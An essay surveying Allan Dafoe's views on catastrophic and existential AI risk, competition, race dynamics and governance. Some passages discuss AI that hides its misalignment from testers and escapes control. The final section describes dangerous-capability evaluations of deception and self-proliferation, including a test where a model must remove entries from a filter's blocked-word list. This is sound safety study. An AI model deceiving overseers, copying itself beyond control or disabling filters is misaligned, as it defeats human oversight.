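# Allan Dafoe's views on catastrophic and existential risk from advanced AI

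## Who is Allan Dafoe, and what ideas did he bring to AI risk?

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on the safety and governance of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at the University of Oxford. Since 2016 he has spoken and written publicly about how AI could cause harm on a very large scale. Much of what he says about this builds on his earlier research, first on how technology shapes history and then on why great powers fight or stay at peace.

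Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as a great-power war or mass deaths, from which humanity might still recover. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Alignment means making an AI system behave as the person or organization deploying it intends, whether or not those intentions are good. Two governments at war with each other can both have perfectly aligned systems.

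Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs better than skilled humans at most tasks. Dafoe co-wrote a paper on how to define it. In an interview published in 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he complained that people picture AGI as a single machine with human strengths and weaknesses. He treats it as a wide range of possible systems that are likely to have uneven abilities. "Most tasks" could mean half of all economically relevant tasks or 99% of them, but he would avoid 100% because a few odd tasks may remain unautomated long after the main effects of AGI have arrived. He also thinks a narrow system, well short of AGI, could pose a catastrophic risk.

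### From the study of war to DeepMind

Dafoe was a professor at Yale before 2016. The Oxford Martin School's short profile *Allan Dafoe* describes his research there on the causes of peace among liberal states and on reputation and honour as motives for war. He then led GovAI at Oxford, and he helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes work on AI systems that are better at solving cooperation problems.

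Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021. He was already informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and he told 80,000 Hours that he could advise them better from inside, where he would see the decisions they faced. The move reflected his view of history, that the outcome of a crisis depends heavily on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. He expected DeepMind to have a large influence on AGI, and he thought Hassabis and Legg were unusually safety-conscious, competent and wise. He was publicly assessing his own bosses, though his judgement of them may be sincere and correct.

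Dafoe's title has changed several times. GovAI lists what appears to be the current one, Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced general-purpose models). The Oxford Martin School lists him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, the title he used in July 2024 on *Select Recorded Talks*, a page of his website.

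Dafoe was therefore an academic when he wrote and spoke about AI before 2021, and a company employee afterwards. In the 2025 interview he speaks in both roles. About an hour and three quarters in, the host, Rob Wiblin, says that they have so far been talking "in a personal capacity" and that he will now question Dafoe as a DeepMind employee. They discuss technology and history before that point and Google's safety testing after it. Wiblin's division is rough, though. The personal part includes the AGI paper, which Dafoe co-wrote in 2023 while at DeepMind. They discuss structural risk, meaning harm that arises from the incentives around a technology, in the company part, although he had published on it with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019.

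### The argument from competition

Dafoe opened a paper with the question "Who — if anyone — controls technological change?" The question grew out of a thesis on technological determinism, a family of views in which technology follows its own logic and shapes society at least as much as society shapes it.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he came to the subject because history does not look like the sum of what everyone is trying to achieve. Efforts to push the system in one direction may be offset, sometimes completely. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. The density of transistors on a chip has climbed so steadily that engineers can predict it years ahead. Few people would have chosen some of these trends. The move to farming probably left the median person in worse health for thousands of years, but it spread anyway.

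Sunk costs may be part of the explanation. A city built around the car is hard to turn back into a dense centre where people walk. Dafoe accepts this, but he suspects that scholars overrate early choices, and AI is one of his examples. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. If they had missed it, he argues, some student with access to cheap computing would soon have found it.

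Dafoe uses competition to explain why very different societies end up with the same technologies, which sunk costs do not explain. An earlier writer had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." When a new technology appears, each group can at first use it or ignore it. If one group then finds a use that makes it richer or stronger in war, the others' trade and security begin to suffer. They can adopt the technology too, or refuse and gradually lose resources to the group that has it. Given long enough, the way of life that spreads is the one that competes well, whatever people would have preferred.

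Dafoe pictures the process as layers of selection. Two people deciding what to build are constrained only by their own ideas. If they want their invention to be used everywhere, they will need money and so will face economic competition. Over centuries, their society will also face armed neighbours. In his thesis, he placed the natural environment above economic and military competition, since a society can beat its rivals and still ruin the land it depends on.

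The argument is important for his later views on AI because it holds even if nobody is malicious and the technology works exactly as its makers intended.

Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion hardly shapes its housing policy. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, but added that warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics. He also gave a British example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its taste for local government, until they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had legislated for the grid in 1926, so the example illustrates the pressure of cost better than that of war.

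His other answer is that people respond to threats before they arrive. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another, and Dafoe thinks societies anticipate defeat in a similar way, a process he calls vicarious selection. This explains how war could shape societies that seldom fight. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any modernising reform can be read as a response to anticipated competition, and a critic can attribute the same reform to capitalist ideology or a cult of military greatness. Dafoe himself calls this a methodological challenge, and to address it he needed a case in which the arrival of outside pressure was easy to see.

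### Japan and the gun

He found it in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. As Dafoe tells it, Japan had firearms and cannon at the start and "uninvented" them. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. For more than two centuries afterward, Japan kept a feudal order with the samurai at the top and had little contact with the outside world.

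In Dafoe's reading, the Japanese had made a real choice about technology, but it lasted only until Western powers forced a different one on them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived under orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind. He demonstrated their guns and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government under the emperor set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan was able to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

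The first half of this story is wrong, or at least badly overstated. The American writer Noel Perrin popularised the idea of a Japan without guns in a 1979 book, and Japanese historians have rejected it for decades. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, sets out their evidence. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class held 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836. Even the "sword hunt" of 1588, which preceded the Tokugawa, was mostly meant to stop peasants from carrying swords and so mark off the warriors as a class.

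Dafoe's version has a basis in fact. The shogunate tightly restricted gunmaking and paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they produced any guns, and output fell as the peace went on. But according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate, so the knowledge of how to make guns was not lost.

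The correction doesn't affect Dafoe's account of Perry's arrival and the rush to modernise that followed, but it removes his evidence that a whole society once gave up a plainly useful weapon and suffered no harm from doing so for two hundred years. A simpler explanation is that Japan had no serious wars to fight after the 1630s, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons and good reason to keep them away from possible rebels. This fits a theory in which competition drives adoption, but provides much less evidence about whether people can resist competitive pressure once they feel it.

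China complicates the second half of the story. The Qing empire also faced stronger Western powers in the nineteenth century, but it failed to modernise its state where Japan succeeded. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) set out to explain this contrast, starting from the observation that states under threat differ in their ability to reform. Dafoe's theory allows for groups that fail to adapt and lose out, so it fits China as well as Japan. But it doesn't predict whether a particular state under pressure will adapt or suffer. To explain that, a historian has to look at institutions and at what the people in charge believed.

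Dafoe says he went looking for a community that had defied the demands of competition, and he admits that such clear examples are rare in history. Elsewhere people copy the powerful out of admiration as well as fear, and the motives are hard to separate. As Wiblin pointed out, Japan was an island, which gave it far more time than a country on the Asian steppe would have had. The gap in power when Perry arrived was also enormous. One case chosen for its clarity can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it decides the outcome. That would take a broader sample, including technologies that states gave up without suffering for it, and the interview has no such cases.

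### "You see people"

Social constructivists reject this whole approach. They were reacting to writers of the 1960s to 1980s such as Lewis Mumford, who described "the Machine" as a force driving society, and Jacques Ellul, who thought people choose only under the pressure of technical efficiency. The constructivists replied that if you look closely at any real invention, you find no such force, only people with interests and ideas arguing about what to build. In their view, nothing determined in advance which of the many early bicycle designs would win. Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell in a department that held this view, and he recalls his teachers telling him that determinism was a straw man that no serious person defended.

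The objection is also moral, because if competition determines what everyone does, a company or government can excuse harmful actions by saying it had no choice. Dotson (2015) says that determinism's antidemocratic slant is well recognised among scholars of technology, and critics now make the same complaint about claims that AGI is inevitable.

Dafoe's reply is mostly about scale. Researchers who study laboratories and meetings find individual decisions because that is what their methods can detect, while researchers who compare civilisations over centuries find patterns. He thinks both can be right. Wars are rare in any one place and decade but constant over the long run, so a close-up study will tend to miss their effects.

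Dafoe illustrates the point with an imaginary science of waves. One school studies wind and another studies stones thrown into water. A third researcher notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain why. The first two schools would be wrong to dismiss that finding merely because it lacked a mechanism. This is reasonable, but anyone on the coast can check the tidal prediction every day. History supplies far fewer independent trials, and the patterns Dafoe wants to explain are looser. He grants that a missing mechanism is a real challenge for large-scale theories, and he proposes military and economic competition as that mechanism.

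Dafoe gives a practical answer to the moral complaint: people who want to change the course of technology will waste their effort unless they accurately understand what will resist them. His move to DeepMind follows a similar logic, since it was a bet that individuals matter a great deal at certain moments even if larger forces win over the long run. The two beliefs are compatible, but the theory can't be used to tell how long such a moment lasts, which may be the most important thing to know in the case of AI.

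### What this implies for AI safety work

Dafoe applies the same suspicion to his own field. The case for AI safety research is that extra effort now will produce protections earlier than the market would, like inventing the seatbelt before the car. He calls that research a very good bet, but he asks how much of it would have happened anyway. Researchers worried about AGI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and companies then used it to make chatbots worth paying for. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, the method might have arrived perhaps two years later, once companies needed it.

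He concludes that safety researchers should look for problems that the market will not solve in time. His example is a system that hides its misalignment from the people testing it. Today's products might give companies little reason to prepare for that, and the problem could first appear around the time AI becomes powerful enough for it to matter.

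## How likely and how severe does he say an AI catastrophe could be?

Dafoe has said since 2016 that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A search of his talks, interviews and essays found no probability that he gives as his own, though he may hold one privately. Many people in the industry do give one, which they call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess at the chance that AI causes a doomsday, and adds that nobody has a scientific way to calculate it. The guesses are hard to compare because some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

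### The exchange with Oren Etzioni

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". It criticized *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people. Dafoe, then at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied the same year in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

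Much of the dispute was about two surveys. By Dafoe and Russell's account, Etzioni had asked AI researchers only when they expected superintelligence to arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of them saw a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm as well as dates. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

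Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. The two surveys' timing answers didn't conflict, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also gave dates over 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Russell had picked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. They seem to be right on all this. But Bostrom's 15% is weaker evidence of existential risk than it sounds, because it combines catastrophe with outcomes that are merely more bad than good, which could include mass unemployment without any deaths.

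They also argued that a risk can matter long before it is close, because the harm would be just as bad in fifty years as in five and preparing for it may take decades. They gave the example of climate change, which sensible people don't ignore just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. Their other example was the physicist Lord Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but one case doesn't show how often this happens, and many promised technologies have never arrived.

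In his published response, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which he said he had supplied in his article. He wrote that he still disagreed on many of the details and that "time will tell". He didn't answer the complaint that his survey had not included a question about a threat.

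### Small chances of very large harms

According to the summary of a talk Dafoe gave in Boston in 2017, AI "could pose existential risks". He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and he began with war. Some of his colleagues thought great-power war had become too unlikely to worry about. Dafoe answered that "you can't just round a small number down to zero." The two world wars account for most of the recorded deaths from violent conflict. If the pattern in that record extends to larger wars, most of the expected harm from war comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more, though none that large has ever happened.

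He then extended the reasoning to extinction. If a billion people lived on Earth at a time and humanity lasted another billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then save a thousand lives on average.

Dafoe told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously, with good reason. The calculation includes a future so large that almost any imaginable threat outweighs every present problem. It also depends on counting people who may never exist roughly as much as people alive now. Still, the calculation explains why he regards extinction as far worse than a catastrophe that kills most people but lets the survivors rebuild, though it doesn't estimate how likely either is.

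Dafoe addresses likelihood more explicitly in his slides for another talk that year, *Governing the AI Revolution*. He lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that anyone who pays attention to a technological risk must think it probable, or think the technology bad on balance. Paying attention implies only that attention could reduce the risk. He also warns against being too sure that something will or won't happen, and against giving up on studying it because the answer is uncertain.

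He was just as uncertain about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In one slide, he suggested that safety might add 10% to 1,000% to the cost of development, and that the problem could be fairly easy or nearly impossible, like landing on the Moon without a test launch. That uncertainty would make it hard to give a precise probability of failure.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Dafoe, Katja Grace and three other colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about "human-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines better than humans at every task. The researchers gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Their median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, which is easily mistaken for Dafoe's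 own estimate.

In the Boston talk, Dafoe remarked that an industry rarely says its activities carry "a 5% chance of human extinction". This overstates the survey result, since extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome and some respondents may have had something else in mind. The 5% also assumes that human-level AI arrives, so it does not account for how likely that is. Dafoe did not adopt the figure himself, and said the goal should be to push the real number, whatever it is, as close to zero as possible.

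He did endorse a different number from the survey, saying that on reflection a 10–20% chance of human-level machine intelligence arriving within 10 or 20 years seemed right to him. That forecast covers only when the technology will exist, so accepting it doesn't imply believing the technology will be harmful.

Even the forecasts of timing depended on how the question was asked. The survey team asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the team considered a logically similar question. This group gave much later dates, with a median of 100 years for a 50% chance. Dafoe said in 2018 that the survey wasn't really authoritative, because experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it. It is even harder to judge who can forecast extinction, because nobody has a record of past forecasts to check.

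In the newest comparable survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so a minority must have given much higher answers. Unlike the earlier question, this one set a deadline and did not assume that human-level AI would be built. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such estimates at all.

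### The portfolio argument

Dafoe argues for acting even without a reliable estimate of the risk. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Wiblin asked what he would tell people who think superintelligence is a long way off. Dafoe replied that society should hold a portfolio of policy investments against different risks, and should put some research and policy effort into any potentially large risk it cannot confidently rule out.

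As an invented example, suppose that a government has £10 million to spend and that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. The first £5 million spent on AI research would remove one thousandth of whatever risk there is. A second £5 million would remove a tenth as much, because the researchers would already have taken the easy steps. Every £5 million spent on preventing pandemics would save 2,000 lives.

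| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the first £5 million on AI | Expected lives saved by the second | Best use of the £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 | All on AI |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | Half on AI, half on pandemics |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | All on pandemics |

The government can't rule out the catastrophe in any of these cases, but in the last one it does better to spend nothing on AI. So Dafoe's conclusion holds only if the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny and the spending is likely to do some good. In that case, "it's probably decades away" is a poor reason to spend nothing. The argument doesn't settle whether to spend £5 million or £5 billion, because that depends on the probability and on how quickly the returns fall, and people disagree about both. The table also omits a benefit of research. A small early programme might show whether the true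 chance is closer to 5% or to 0.01% before the government spends more.

Dafoe didn't rely only on the possibility of a catastrophe. He called the portfolio argument merely the easiest response, and went on to say that the AI of the time could already produce "extreme systemic risks", such as mass unemployment and a less stable nuclear balance, without any further scientific advance. A critic could answer an argument from possibility alone by saying that nobody can rule out an alien invasion either. The essay on unreliable probabilities uses that example, since governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about aliens.

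He also gave reasons to think that warning time could be short, including AI's progress on the Atari game Frostbite. From 2013 to the middle of 2015, AI systems could barely play it, and someone extending the trend might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100. By the end of 2015, researchers had published systems that reached that level. Dafoe acknowledged that progress on other games had been steadier. He said that "basically, we don't know" when human-level AI would arrive, since nobody has ever watched it happen.

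### What counts as existential

Dafoe (2020) used his strongest language about severity in the September essay *AI Governance*, where he wrote that superintelligent AI could pose a threat to human control and existence that "dwarfs" other risks, natural or man-made. He was describing what he called the superintelligence perspective, which imagines an AI agent vastly more capable than any human. He sees value in this perspective but gives equal standing to two others, one that imagines many different AI systems and one that treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. In his view, a superintelligent agent would be sufficient for an existential risk but isn't necessary for one.

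The essay also considers ways humanity could survive and still lose its future. For instance, AI could make a worldwide totalitarian government impossible to overthrow, or there could be value erosion, the gradual loss of things people care about because competition rewards those who give them up. Other developments might destroy nothing themselves but make a later disaster more likely. Dafoe compares these to smoking and points out that persuading people not to smoke can prevent more cancer deaths than investing in chemotherapy.

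Here he also recommends a broad portfolio of research topics within AI governance. He admits that breadth makes the choice harder, because a funder who gives some weight to everything has many more options to compare. In an undated profile for the University of Oxford, he called the risks of AI "substantial" and said he believed its governance would be "the defining global issue of the century".

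### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 Dafoe signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The one-sentence statement calls on the world to treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it gives nuclear war and pandemics as examples of those. The center's list of signatories, as of 31 May 2023, names him as AGI Strategy and Governance Team Lead at Google DeepMind. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

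Anyone who signs this statement accepts that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that reducing it should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, date or cause, and it recommends no policy. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could sign it, whether they want to halt AI development or speed it up under better safeguards. The word "alongside" leaves open whether AI should receive as much money as nuclear disarmament or merely appear on the same list. The statement is also narrower than Dafoe's essay, because it covers extinction but not permanent dictatorship.

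The organisers wanted many signatures, and such a brief sentence was easy for many people to accept. Their stated aim was to create common knowledge, so that people who took the severe risks seriously would know how many others did. The Center for AI Safety lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with a former president of Estonia. DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that Yann LeCun of Meta did not sign, though the two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him did.

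Dafoe's signature adds a little evidence of what he believes. Hassabis and Legg, whom he had joined DeepMind to advise, also signed, so signing probably did him no harm at work. But he had been calling AI a possible existential risk for years before he joined the company.

Critics say statements like this distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. Some add that the distraction benefits the companies by shifting scrutiny from their products to hypothetical future machines. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied in the press release that industry and governments need to address the risk of extinction while also addressing immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use.

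Dafoe said in 2017 that long-term problems often look like near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold", and that they are often best addressed in the present. A rule that makes companies test their systems could help with both. These replies show that people can care about both kinds of harm, but not that politicians and journalists, who have limited time, divide their attention well.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

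In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe called AGI "probably the most important historical development". This is a claim about the size of its effects, both good and bad. He said the benefits would be profound if people built it safely. He also said Cold War brinkmanship had arguably caused humanity more expected harm than the world wars, although no nuclear war took place. As in 2017, he counted the risk of a disaster as a harm even if the disaster never happened.

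Wiblin told Dafoe that some campaigners are furious at AI companies for exposing everyone to a disaster that could kill them. Dafoe said it was important to take their concern seriously, then talked about public education, scientific benefits and citizens' assemblies. He neither accepted nor disputed that the disaster was possible. He was a senior DeepMind employee at the time, which gave him obvious reasons not to estimate the chance that the company's product would kill people.

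He made one forecast that others could check, and it was a good one, though loosely worded. He could imagine "quite significant capabilities" in cybersecurity within six to eighteen months, even though Google's model had just scored poorly on his team's tests. By June 2026, an AI system had found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

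A 145-page paper from his employer, Google DeepMind, also addresses harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). That threshold includes both existential catastrophes and ones from which people would recover.

The Linux example comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper Dafoe wrote with 13 others about how far AI might go beyond human level. It uses ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for a system more capable than large organisations of people. The paper estimates that effective computing power, meaning hardware adjusted for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. That figure is rounded down from 11.25, the product of yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times).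 Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, although abilities might grow much more slowly.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a further acceleration over the next few years, and Dafoe's portfolio argument depends on this kind of premise. They are equally open to a slowdown, since current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. They also say AGI might change society no more than the internet or the smartphone did.

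## How does he think a catastrophe could happen?

In 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided its risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a careless engineer or a criminal. They proposed also looking at structural risk, which is harm from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, including harm from the ways AI changes them.

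Dafoe and a co-author compared an AI catastrophe to an avalanche. One skier may set it off, but if the slope is steep enough, another would have done so the next day. They thought it more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than who set off the avalanche.

### How AI and incentives affect each other

AI can make a dangerous choice more attractive to people who mean no harm. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and submarines are good for this because they are hard to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could make submarines easier to track by collecting and processing more data. A government that feared losing its submarines would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could start a war without anyone using AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible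 this scenario was.

Incentives also affect how people build AI. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Putting less pressure on the engineers might have helped prevent the crash, as might hiring more capable ones.

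Dafoe uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example of danger that involves neither a malfunction nor a criminal. He told 80,000 Hours that the legitimate leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war, although their weapons had no design flaw and they were acting on behalf of their countries. The rivalry between the two states gave each leader a reason to take that risk.

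The Cuban missile crisis doesn't fit the avalanche comparison very well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that in many situations, one person behaving differently would barely change the risk. But Kennedy or Khrushchev could probably have changed it a great deal, and Dafoe believes that individuals matter most at such moments. The US-Soviet rivalry explains why the Cold War kept producing nuclear crises better than it explains how this one went.

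In 2018, Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris four examples of the dangers he saw in the AI of the time:

- AI could replace workers on a large scale and increase unemployment and inequality.
- A few companies could dominate AI services, because customers supply data that improves the product and attracts more customers. Governments might then turn away from free trade to build up national champions.
- Cameras and algorithms could let a government track everyone, and autonomous weapons could fire on protesters when human soldiers would have refused.
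- Sensors could reveal most missile submarines and mobile launchers, while faster missiles left leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

The interview's written summary lists five items because it separates repressive weapons from surveillance. Not every item is a purely structural risk, since a dictator who turns autonomous weapons on protesters is misusing them. Unemployment isn't a catastrophe by itself, but Dafoe writes in a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* that workers who lose their economic value could also lose the relative equality that supports democracy, and that the upheaval could bring radical regimes to power.

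### A race that both sides lose

Competition can hurt everyone even when no one intends harm. In an invented example, two companies are developing the same powerful system. Each can be careful, or it can be hasty and finish sooner by skipping safety tests. The payoffs include profits and each company's share of the damage from accidents. The numbers are not Dafoe's.

| | Company B is careful | Company B is hasty |
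|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | 50 each | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| Company A is hasty | A gets 65, B gets 5 | 20 each |

If A expects B to be careful, haste earns A 65 instead of 50. If A expects B to be hasty, haste earns A 20 instead of 5. So A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose haste and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each by both being careful. A company that switches to being careful while its rival stays hasty drops from 20 to 5, so neither can improve its result alone.

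If a regulator fines hasty companies 10, haste is still the better choice, because it is worth 15 more than care whatever the other company does. With a fine of 20, care is better, since a company gets 50 instead of 45 if the other is careful and 5 instead of 0 if the other is hasty. Any penalty above 15 has this effect, and once both companies are careful, neither has to pay it.

The result depends on the payoffs. If accidents would probably ruin the company that caused them, being the only hasty company might be worth only 40, and a company that expected its rival to be careful would be careful too. A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay made the related objection that competition often improves safety, since customers will pay more for safe cars, and that it does harm mainly when the damage falls on outsiders. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a developer win. He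 added that a close contest can lead a competitor to accept more danger even when nobody else is at risk.

In the handbook chapter, he uses a different model, in which two players keep raising the level of risk until one gives up. Under the usual assumptions, the risk each player takes is, on average, equivalent to losing a third of the prize's value. Dafoe applies this to leaders who think that winning an AI race would improve on the present as much as the present improves on nuclear war. He concludes that they should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. But a third is the model's average, and the risk in a particular race could be much lower or higher. The figure also isn't a forecast, because few leaders may value winning so highly. Dafoe thinks real leaders could behave worse than the model's rational players, because each may believe its own work is safer than its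 rival's and respond to the rival's apparent recklessness by taking more risks.

Within a country, a legislature and courts can change incentives by penalizing dangerous behavior, but no authority can do this to the great powers. A treaty would need agreement on which actions are too dangerous, a way to check compliance, and a punishment for cheating. Checking compliance is difficult because inspectors have to see enough to reassure a rival without revealing secrets that would help it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But Dafoe expects military AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because its dangerous uses are difficult to separate from beneficial ones. He also thinks better AI may keep adding to a country's power, while a 300th warhead adds little.

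### Value erosion

Dafoe's idea of value erosion extends the argument about safety to anything else that people can sacrifice for an advantage. In the 2020 essay, he suggests privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible examples. The handbook chapter cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. He planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe fears that, in the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread could lock in bad values.

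The examples are open to dispute. The reader who wrote about cars also pointed out that many people willingly gave up privacy for cheaper or better services, and may be happy with the trade. A broader objection is that people have become healthier and freer over two centuries of fierce competition and rapid invention. Dafoe answers that industry needed human labour, and that educated, free workers were especially productive, so a country gained wealth and power by treating its people well. If AI does most of the work, governments will need their citizens less, and competition could start to reward neglecting them.

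That is a plausible explanation of the past, but the prediction depends on AI replacing human labour more than it makes that labour more valuable. Dafoe says value erosion needs much more study. Because it is gradual, people might have time to notice it and agree on a response, or they might never find it urgent enough to act.

### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment is not enough for a good outcome and may not even be necessary. He first imagined a world that has solved only 90% of the alignment problem. AI systems there do what people want within certain limits, and everyone knows they can't be trusted beyond them. If governments coordinate, they can use the systems only where it is safe. He then imagined a world that has solved alignment completely, but where rival great powers each have AI that faithfully serves them against the others. He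 thought this world could still go badly, because wars between great powers have done enormous harm. He called the claim that alignment may not be necessary a strong one, and made it partly to motivate research on AI that helps people and machines cooperate.

Alignment seems clearly insufficient, because even without a war, systems can together do damage that none of their owners wanted. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs whose rules made sense in normal conditions set off a sudden collapse in prices, until emergency safeguards stopped trading. Dafoe mentions the military writer Paul Scharre's worry that automated weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way, and two armies would have no equivalent of a stock exchange to halt them.

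The claim that alignment may be unnecessary is weaker, because Dafoe's idea of coordination includes much of what coordination is supposed to provide. His coordinated humanity acts "with wisdom and prudence" and can appoint "a reasonable decision maker" to weigh the risks. But governments can agree on something foolish or oppressive, and in the handbook chapter he warns that too much political centralisation could lead to global totalitarianism.

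His example also assumes that people know where the safe limits are. If a system could hide its misalignment, every government might approve it after the same misleading tests. Coordination removes the pressure to take known risks, but people could still miss others. A coordinated world would have more time for alignment research, but would still need it to find out what its systems could safely do. Dafoe says the world would ideally have both alignment and coordination.

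### Accidents and misuse

Dafoe also takes seriously the more familiar danger of out-of-control AI. In the handbook chapter, he responds to people who find it implausible by comparing it with the old political problem of controlling armies and corporations. Societies have never fully solved that problem, and their safeguards sometimes fail, as in a military coup or the accounting fraud at Enron. AI could be harder to control because an overseer much less intelligent than the system might not know what questions to ask.

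His team at DeepMind runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do things that could enable severe harm. A 2024 paper from the company covered persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, "self-proliferation" (starting new copies of a model outside its developer's control) and reasoning about its own situation. DeepMind handled biological threats separately. In one test, researchers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a text containing words that a filter kept blanking out. To succeed, it had to find the file listing the blocked words and remove them. The model did poorly on such tests. Its scores, now long out of date, were 3 out of 5 for persuasion and 1 or 2 for the rest, on a scale that Dafoe called very subjective.

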